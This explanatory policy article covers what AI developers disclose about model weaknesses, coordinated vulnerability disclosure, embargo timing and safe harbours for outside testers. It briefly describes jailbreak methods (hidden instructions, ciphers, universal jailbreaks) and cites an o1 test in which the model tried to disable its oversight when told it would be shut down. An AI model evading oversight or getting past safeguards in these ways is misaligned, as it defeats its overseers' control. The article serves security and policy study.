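# What AI developers should disclose about their models: vulnerability reporting, government access and confidentiality

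## What can a developer disclose about a model, and to whom?

Disclosure means that an AI developer tells people outside the company something it knows about its model, such as a weakness, a worrying ability, an accident, or how the company tested it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually know these things first because they train and use a model before they sell access to it. Governments and researchers have pressed them to share more. Developers make some disclosures to officials in confidence and publish others on their websites.

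A company can usually publish a summary of its safety tests without helping an attacker. Publishing working instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards could help one, and so could publishing details of an unrepaired bug that a model has found in somebody else's software.

### Five kinds of information

A model vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, let the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test non-public versions of their filters. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*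 that the officials found ways to slip hostile instructions into text the model reads and to hide a request in a cipher. They also found universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as techniques that consistently bypass safety measures across many harmful queries. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm even when it works as designed. Anthropic disclosed such a capability, not a defect, when it reported a large jump in the hacking skill of its Mythos model before releasing it. In June 2026 the company released two products, Mythos 5, for vetted defenders, and Fable 5. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, describes them as the same underlying system with safeguards lifted in some areas for one of them, so both had the same underlying capability.

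Software vulnerabilities are weaknesses in ordinary program code, and AI models now find them in large numbers. Anthropic says its models' discoveries include CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the free operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger run code on someone else's machine without a password. Because the flaw is in FreeBSD, Anthropic is in the same position as an outside security researcher who has found a flaw in another organisation's product.

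One attack can involve all of these. For example, someone might use a jailbreak to get a model to exploit a bug in a hospital's mail server. The AI developer can repair the safeguard, but only the maker of the mail software can repair the bug, and neither repair removes the model's hacking skill.

If the attack succeeds, or nearly does, it is an incident, meaning an event in which a model or its theft caused harm or came close to it. The 2026 cases of AI models breaking into other companies' systems are examples. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses a narrower definition. It counts only real events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy as incidents, and classes conditions that might lead to one as "hazards". A near miss could therefore be classed as either, depending on the reporting system.

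Lastly, developers describe their safety plans and how they tested their models, often in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from OpenAI's system card for o1. Evaluators led the model to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and it tried to disable the oversight 5% of the time.

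### Recipients and timing

A developer can disclose any of this to a government body in confidence, to other developers, to vetted outside testers or to the public. Anthropic, for example, gave internal documents to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its questions about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. These recipients differ a good deal in what they can usefully do with the information.

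| Information | Government body | Other developers | Vetted testers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vulnerability | Retest the safeguard; warn agencies that use the model | Check their own models for the same weakness | Reproduce it; attack the repaired version | Stop relying on the safeguard |
| Dangerous capability | Prepare defences; restrict the model | Look for it in their own next models | Measure it independently | Debate whether to allow release |
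| Software vulnerability | Protect state systems; coordinate several makers | Protect their own systems | Confirm that the flaw is real | Install the fix |
| Incident | Investigate; warn other likely victims | Search their logs for the same failure | Reconstruct the cause | Protect themselves; seek redress |
| Tests and safety plans | Check them against the law | Adopt better methods | Check the claims | Hold the developer to its word |
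| Possible misuse | Use flaws for its own hacking; leak trade secrets | Copy methods; speed up to match a rival | Leak or sell details | Attackers use the flaws; rivals copy the methods |

Public disclosure is difficult because it reaches criminals as well as customers. If the disclosure concerns a software vulnerability, the maker of the faulty program also has a claim to hear about it first, since it may be the only party able to fix it. A government has powers that no other recipient has. For example, according to *Policy Pulse*, the US government invoked its export-control authority to pull Mythos 5 three days after the model's release in June.

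Bommasani and colleagues propose a rough division by audience. Developers can publish general facts about a model's risks, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. They should report the details of a specific vulnerability first to those who can fix it. They can share commercially sensitive material with the government, provided the government keeps it secure. Charnock and colleagues propose much the same arrangement for models that companies use internally, with summaries for the public and the full account for regulators or for outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They add that some information only needs to stay confidential briefly. For example, a developer could immediately tell regulators which family a model belongs to, and publish that information after a short delay.

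What a developer can disclose depends on when it reports. During training, it can report early test scores, how much computing power it devotes to internal work, and what it already lets the unfinished model do. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on a few benchmarks at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Before release, outsiders can still test the model and the developer can still change its plans. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that reporting at these early stages should be mandatory, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed. At release, developers usually report in a system card. After an incident, a developer can report what went wrong, which no earlier test could have established, but by then someone may have been harmed.

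A disclosure is mandatory if the law requires it and voluntary otherwise. Either kind can be public or private. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to privately send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. Anthropic's early announcement about Mythos was voluntary and public. Developers also voluntarily promise to inform governments privately, though the wording can leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities, where appropriate, if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The study gave the company half marks on this point because of words like "may" and "aim to".

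### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Much of the vocabulary of AI disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers and software makers have adopted coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Two guides set out the steps. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

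1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, ideally with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. If the maker cannot be reached, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, within two or three business days if it follows CISA's suggestion, then reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker writes a patch, or finds another remedy such as a change of settings, and the finder checks that it works.
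4. The maker publishes an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a standard identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
5. Users install the fix.

Between the report and the advisory, those who know of the flaw observe an embargo, an agreement not to publish it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the maker may never fix the flaw. For over a decade, Google's researchers let makers choose the publication date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Google then set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. To avoid these delays, the team adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025, it had published 95 out of 2,131 flaws without a patch.

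These deadlines are now shrinking because AI models make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. Project Zero used to hold back details for another 30 days after a timely fix. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that it dropped this extra period in November 2026 and announced that it would cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. For reports from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The target is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, sets no fixed deadline, and the company usually waits for the maker's consent.

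Developers also have options between silence and full publication. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report, but withhold every technical detail. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short string computed from the details that reveals nothing about them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the record.

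Finding software flaws is now faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about one in eight, had been patched. That figure will rise because patches lag behind reports. Some of the reports sent without an outside check may be mistaken, but outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably explain little of the gap between reports and patches.

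### Why a trained model is harder to repair

The second of these five steps, confirmation, is harder when the vulnerability is in a model. A faulty program usually fails in the same way each time it is given the same input under the same conditions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. For example, o1 attempted to disable oversight in 5% of runs. At that rate, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing the behaviour, and needs 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

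It is hard to confirm that a fix has worked. If a model behaves well in all 300 trials after the fix, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit may be too weak for a service that handles millions of requests, and it covers only the prompts the tester thought to try.

The third step, the fix, is harder still. FreeBSD's maintainers could trace their flaw to a function that let data overrun the memory set aside for it, and correct that function. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts together, and generally no single part of them permits a jailbreak. The developer can train the model further or put a filter around it, but either may block the reported wording and miss a paraphrase, or make the model refuse harmless requests. With the cipher trick, for example, a filter that recognises a dangerous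 question in plain English may not recognise it in code, and users can choose from an unlimited number of codes.

Some doubt that this calls for new rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from software flaws. Where an attack on a model ends in a familiar breach, such as an intruder running code on a company's servers, existing policies may cover it. Those policies seem to suit flaws in the software around a model. If hostile text in an email can make an AI assistant delete files, for example, an engineer can remove the assistant's permission to do so. They seem much less suited to a jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge, because the harm lies in the answer itself and there is no permission to remove.

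A jailbreak report may concern more than one developer. Bommasani and colleagues point to research in which jailbreaks for one language model also worked on many others, including models from different developers. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products share a component, and CERT/CC has procedures for such cases. There, the finder can identify the affected products by checking which ones use the component, but with a jailbreak the finder may have to try it on every model. Longpre and colleagues note that developers who receive such a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to contact each company through its own reporting channel. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends central clearing houses that would forward each report to the companies and agencies that had subscribed to its subject. However, CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many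 participants are more likely to leak.

Whether a developer can fix every copy of a model depends on how it released the model. If customers use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can change it for all of them at once. In this respect, the model is easier to fix than software that millions of people have to update. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek-R1, and run them on their own machine, and the developer can't recall those copies. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the old weakness will keep the old file. No patch will fix every copy, so an embargo on disclosing the weakness can't be timed to end with one.

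## When does revealing a weakness improve security?

Publishing a weakness informs both potential attackers and defenders, so it improves security only when the defenders gain more. Legal scholars and economists studied this question for ordinary software long before people began jailbreaking language models. They produced some useful theory and a modest amount of data, much of it 15 to 25 years old. How far this work applies to AI depends largely on whether anyone can fix the weakness once they know about it.

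### Who gains more from publication

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) reconciled two contradictory sayings, the cryptographers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." He did so by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Answering "a little" or "a lot" to each question gives four cases, shown here with present-day examples from AI.

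| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: the fact that jailbreaks exist | Open source: a better way to test a filter |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: a working jailbreak for a model that anyone can download | Information sharing: an unpatched flaw that an AI model found in widely used software |

According to Swire, people who favour openness assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to everyone who needs them. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for AI models than for software.

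How much publication helps attackers depends on what they could learn without it. Swire argued that secrecy works well against a first attack, such as an army crossing a minefield, but badly when attackers can easily make repeated attempts and learn from each one, as hackers can with a copy of a mass-market program. The security researcher Dave Aitel argued in a mailing-list exchange with Swire (Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*) that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system.

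The same distinction separates open-weight models from hosted ones. Anyone who downloads a model can test jailbreaks on it in private for as long as they like. The developer of a hosted model can watch the attempts, ban accounts and change the filter while attackers are still testing it. Still, a popular hosted model has many users and each attempt takes little effort, so a jailbreak probably won't stay secret for long.

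Publication is also less likely to lead to better defences. When someone publishes a flaw in open-source code, any competent programmer can read the code and propose a fix. Outsiders can't do this for a hosted model because they can't see its weights. They can only press the developer to act, or alert other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

Software makers often have to publish a flaw to spread the defence, because they have no other way to reach the millions of users who must install the fix. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everybody overnight without telling anyone, so it lacks one of the best reasons software makers have for publishing. Other reasons remain, such as warning customers who were relying on the safeguard.

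### How long to wait

Swire's model doesn't specify a date for publication. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a Shostack + Friends blog post about a draft of Swire's article, praised the draft but called the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranked each factor as high or low without assigning numbers.

Arora, Telang and Xu modelled the timing of disclosure in the same year. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises their conclusion that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best. Their reasoning is that a fast patch costs the maker money, while its customers bear much of the loss from a slow one, so without a deadline the maker tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A publication date gives the maker a reason to hurry, and whoever sets the date can get a faster patch by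 making it earlier.

Some evidence suggests that makers do respond to disclosure. Arora and colleagues also summarise a 2005 study of records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database, in which makers released patches sooner when disclosure came early. They were faster still with flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. That could be partly because CERT/CC takes on more serious flaws, which makers might hurry to fix anyway.

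A simple calculation shows what is at stake. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that attackers rediscover a secret flaw at a rate of h per day, and that once they have it they cause one unit of loss every day until the fix arrives on day T. The chance that they have found it by day t is 1 - e^(-ht). Adding this up over all the days until the fix gives an expected loss of

T - (1 - e^(-hT))/h

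If someone publishes the flaw at once, attackers start immediately and the loss is T, but T may be smaller because the maker is under more pressure.

| Policy | Loss if h = 0.01 | Loss if h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, fixed on day 90 | 30.7 | 70.2 |
| Secret, fixed on day 45 because of a deadline | 8.8 | 27.1 |
| Published at once, fixed on day 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Secret, no fix within 180 days | 96.5 | 160.0 |
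| Published at once, no fix within 180 days | 180 | 180 |

At the lower rate, the 45-day deadline is the best policy. Halving the wait from 90 days cuts the loss by more than two thirds, because each extra day adds a loss equal to the probability that attackers already have the flaw, which rises from 36% on day 45 to 59% on day 90. At the higher rate, attackers will probably find the flaw within weeks anyway, so immediate publication is best. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a similar result. In its game-theoretic model of makers, users and a hacker, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker needs few resources to search for unknown flaws.

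In this calculation, publication helps only by making the fix arrive sooner. If the fix would arrive on the same day either way, secrecy always does less harm, however high h is. Public pressure can get a lazy software maker to write a patch, but it can't produce a durable fix for a jailbreak if nobody knows how to make one. For a weakness in an open-weight model, T is effectively infinite for the copies that people keep. The case for publishing then has to rest on benefits the formula leaves out, such as letting users take precautions.

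The calculation also assumes that attackers do as much damage in secret as after publication, that they attack on the day of publication, and that the fix ends the damage immediately. Data on real attacks show that none of these assumptions is quite right.

### Publishing AI research

The calculation applies to flaws that somebody can in principle repair, but some AI disclosures instead give readers a new ability. The argument over these began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that computer security researchers often delay publication by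 only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the lessons of computer security may not transfer to AI. In their account, what attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. What defenders gain depends on the same things, and on whether a defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

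Software flaws do well on this test. Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that makers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. They contrasted this with a case in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change.

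Defenders could try to detect the fake instead, but attackers can train their systems against the detector. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that had already passed Grover's detector were harder to catch unless the detector was retrained on many of them. A telephone company would also have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

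Their argument seems strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a developer explains how it trained a model to write exploits, no patch will undo the explanation. The argument is less convincing for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can deploy a fix instantly, though it may struggle to find a good one.

The software side of the comparison has also become less favorable since 2020. Anthropic knows of patches for only a small share of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. A volunteer may take months to get to a patch that takes a week to write. Many software flaws therefore now raise the concern that Shevlane and Dafoe had about AI research, that attackers can use the knowledge sooner than defenders can.

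AI models have probably also shifted the Goldilocks zone, the range of skill at which attackers benefit most from publication. Publication now helps less skilled people, who can ask a model to turn a technical advisory into an attack they could not have developed alone. Highly skilled attackers need the advisory less because they can use models to find flaws themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back. They want researchers to ask instead which policy the whole field should follow. In the calculation above, h should therefore include discovery by attackers but not publication by other researchers.

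### What attackers did after publication

Arora and colleagues were among the first to measure how attackers respond to disclosure. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them was suspicious. They picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week, between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws that were still secret served as the control group.

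Compared with this group, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. That figure looks too high. Between two periods in January 2003, average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but Arora and colleagues entered the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting this lowers the average effect to about 0.25 and eliminates the 0.48 attacks a day that patching an already public flaw appeared to prevent. Their regression, which controls for permanent differences between flaws, gives a smaller effect of publication, 0.11 attacks a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Publication probably encouraged attackers, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

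On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers were learning from the patches. In the worked example, if attackers still needed 40 days, the flaw that someone published at once and the maker fixed on day 20 would have done no harm. Immediate publication would then have been the best policy at either rate.

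*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. It compared flaws that the finder revealed to everyone immediately with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately revealed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

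In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that attacks ended early because full disclosure made defenders act faster, and they do not conclude that private reporting is better. Their explanation is plausible, but alerts record attempted attacks and not the damage done. Early attacks are more likely to reach unprotected machines, so the same number of attempts could do more harm if they come earlier. Finders also chose which flaws to reveal immediately, and those flaws may have differed from the rest.

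Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers may deliberately choose times when security staff are overstretched. This may be their most important finding now that AI models are producing thousands of reports.

Neither study had good data on attacks that happen in secret. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for these in records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before it is public. They took files that exploited known flaws and searched older records for the date each file first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

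This undermines the assumption that an attacker does as much damage in secret as in public. If a secret attacker caused only a tenth of a unit of loss a day, the loss from the 90-day embargo at h = 0.05 would be 7.0 instead of 70.2, and immediate publication would no longer be the best option. However, the number of machines affected can be a misleading measure of damage. One of the 18 flaws was among those used by Stuxnet, a worm aimed at industrial control systems. For such an attack, a few well-chosen targets matter more than a million home computers.

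All three studies concern flaws that makers can usually patch and attackers who worked without AI. They support the general point that publishing a flaw attracts attackers but also makes defenders respond faster. Publishing a jailbreak probably still attracts attackers, since copying a published prompt takes no skill, but it can speed up the defense only if the developer has a fix to release.

### Lessons from breach-notification laws

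Disclosure can also affect how careful companies are. The best evidence comes from laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. These laws are closer to AI incident reporting than to vulnerability disclosure. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had such a law, and all 50 did by 2018 (Kesari, 2024).

Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a warning can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies that fear having to send one can invest in security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether the laws had this effect, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the study compared changes in states that had a law with changes in states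 that did not yet have one. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The effect is small and applies to only part of identity theft. By the researchers' figures, breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts whose source was known. If that share held for all cases, the laws would have prevented about 2% of identity theft overall. The data also depended on victims choosing to complain, and most victims don't know how a thief got their details. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024), a later study of the same laws, calls the question of whether they work "far from settled".

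Romanosky and colleagues did not simply count breaches, because the laws forced companies to report more of them. The official count would have risen even if security had improved. Anyone who judges an AI incident-reporting law by the number of incidents reported will face the same problem.

AI companies might respond less than the companies in this study did, or more. People whose bank details leak can freeze their credit files, but the public can do very little if thieves steal a model's weights, so nearly all the benefit of disclosure would have to come from developers taking more care. Embarrassment gives them only a modest reason to do so. Earlier research that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that a company's share price fell by just 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. A confidential report to a regulator causes no public embarrassment, and works only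 if the regulator acts on it. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can follow up with each of them, which it can't do with every shop that holds credit-card numbers.

### How AI shortens a safe embargo

Before AI models could do much of the work, turning a known flaw into a working attack took time. RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* reports that developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days after an exploitable flaw was found. Bilge and Dumitras tracked flaws published between 2008 and 2011, and 42% of them had exploits in circulation within 30 days of publication.

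In 2025 and 2026, AI models took over a growing part of this work. A capable model can compare a program before and after a patch, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and write and test code that attacks unpatched machines. For some flaws this reduces weeks of skilled labour to hours, and one person can run many copies of the model at once. Holding back details after a patch, as Project Zero used to do, is therefore less useful, because the patch may reveal the flaw.

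Once an attack works, attackers can also quickly try it almost everywhere. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes a honeypot at the University of Dhaka that received its first attack within an hour of going online and then about 5,270 a day. These attacks show how much automated probing any exposed machine already faces, but they had no known connection with AI or any new disclosure, and only 14 led to an attempt to download malware.

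AI affects embargoes mainly by raising h, since the same models that help defenders find flaws also help attackers find them. Older studies give a rough baseline for h. RAND estimated that other people publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year, or roughly 0.00016 a day. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more duplication, with a second person independently finding 12.7% of flaws overall and 21.9% of those in Android. For Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month, which implies a rate of about 0.005 a day in that first month. Both estimates count only people who came forward, so they could miss attackers who kept quiet.

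For each rate, we can calculate the longest embargo that causes less harm than publishing immediately and getting a fix on day 20.

| Rediscovery rate per day | Chance that attackers have the flaw by day 90 | Longest worthwhile embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 (RAND) | 1.4% | about 500 days |
| 0.005 (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 36% | 97 days |
| 0.01 (illustrative) | 59% | 71 days |
| 0.05 (illustrative) | 99% | 37 days |

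At the Android rate, the traditional 90-day deadline is about right. At a rate of 0.05, it is far too long, and Anthropic's planned 45 days for less serious flaws would be slightly too long, but Google's planned 30 would be short enough. The exact limits depend on the invented 20-day fix, and they would be longer if secret attackers do less damage, as Bilge and Dumitras's data suggest. The conclusion that a higher h calls for a shorter embargo depends much less on these choices. However high h is, the longest worthwhile embargo is never shorter than the time the maker would need to fix the flaw under full public pressure, which is 20 days in this example.

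For jailbreaks, h could be higher than for most software flaws, because attackers can automate the search and don't need source code. A short embargo therefore seems sensible for a hosted model if the developer can change a filter within days. Telling more people during the embargo, including government agencies, raises the chance of a leak, which has the same effect as a higher h. Publishing only some of the details has the opposite effect, because attackers must work out the rest themselves.

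A shorter embargo does not reduce the time between a patch's release and its installation. If users take 14 days to install a patch, attackers who need 22 days to build an exploit from it are too late, but attackers who need one day have 13 days to use it. Only faster installation, for example through automatic updates, can shorten this period.

A deadline also won't help if the maker can't meet it. AI models can write patches as well as exploits, but someone still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else. If thousands of flaws reach their deadlines while volunteers are still working through the reports, many will become public without a fix. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helps attackers most at busy times like this.

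## What happens when an outsider finds a flaw in a model?

An embargo can begin only once the finder has told somebody who can fix the flaw. Academics, rival companies, ordinary users and other outsiders who find flaws in AI models often don't know whom to tell, and may have broken the developer's rules by looking for them. Researchers who study this problem mostly use the word "flaws" because it includes failures that need no attacker, such as biased answers.

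Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The new classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

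Other finders get much less attention. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

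### Permission to test

Developers' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that these phrases, read broadly, can deter people from looking for flaws at all. Testing a safeguard involves asking the model for harmful answers, which usually breaches the usage policy too. The developer can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in 2024 that none of seven leading developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

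*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two promises to anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waive any conflicting terms of use. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, and would offer an appeal if it did. The technical promise may matter more for a hosted model, since a researcher can't test it without an account.

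The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* combined this idea with a standard report and a shared system for distributing reports. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, a developer should commit not to take legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic makes a narrower promise not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so people who test the model's safeguards can't be sure that the promise covers them. The promise also doesn't mention account bans.

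HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, tried to standardise such promises in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a framework of authorisation and legal protection for researchers. CyberScoop compares it with the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. HackerOne's framework is voluntary, so it applies only to companies that adopt it.

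State legislators haven't filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten frontier-AI bills from seven states; four of the bills are already law. None restricts security researchers, but none has a safe harbour for those who use a frontier model in their work. The concern is for people who use a model to test other systems, such as a client's network with the client's permission. A law that requires developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks gives them another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of these bills give them no reason to check first whether the user has permission.

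Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention authorisation. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, so a test approved by the system's owner doesn't count. Even in Connecticut, though, nothing stops a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

Disclose.io calls the effect on research an inference, and it's a fairly speculative one. Most of the bills that name cyberattacks concern events that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test would cause. Developers also refused requests for help with security testing before legislators drafted the bills. For example, Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users. The company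 cites the risk of misuse and doesn't mention state law.

### Writing the report

Suppose a teacher uses Heron 2, an invented model whose developer promises that its "reading companion" mode never gives away the ending of a novel. The teacher notices that it sometimes does. The report below combines the fields that Longpre and Appel recommend with some from other proposals.

| Field | The teacher's entry |
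|---|---|
| System | Heron 2, November version, phone app, reading-companion mode, used in Ireland |
| Time | 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Description | Reveals the ending when a reader asks whether a book is worth finishing |
| How to reproduce it | Ask the same question in a new conversation about each of 200 novels, picked at random from a library catalogue; all questions and answers attached |
| Frequency | 24 of 200 answers, or 12% (95% confidence interval: 8% to 17%) |
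| Policy violated | The model card promises that this mode does not reveal endings |
| Tags | Systematic error; no harm so far; no use to an attacker |
| Other systems | Another company's model did the same in 18 of 200 answers |
| Publication | Not yet public; the teacher plans an article in 60 days |

The first field is so detailed because a developer may offer one model in many versions and through many products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the access route and the user's location to fix a flaw, but most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name. Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, so that they can deal with urgent cases first. Only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms.

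The frequency matters because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email has little use, and even if it missed thousands, it may only need new training data. Similarly, one spoiled novel would prove little about Heron. Choosing the novels at random helps answer the suspicion that the teacher picked the worst cases.

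A longer form helps the recipient but discourages the finder. The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database run by MITRE, a non-profit that manages US government research centres. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has up to 30 fields, only six of them required. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be illegal, so the tool doesn't accept those reports and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

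### Where a report can go

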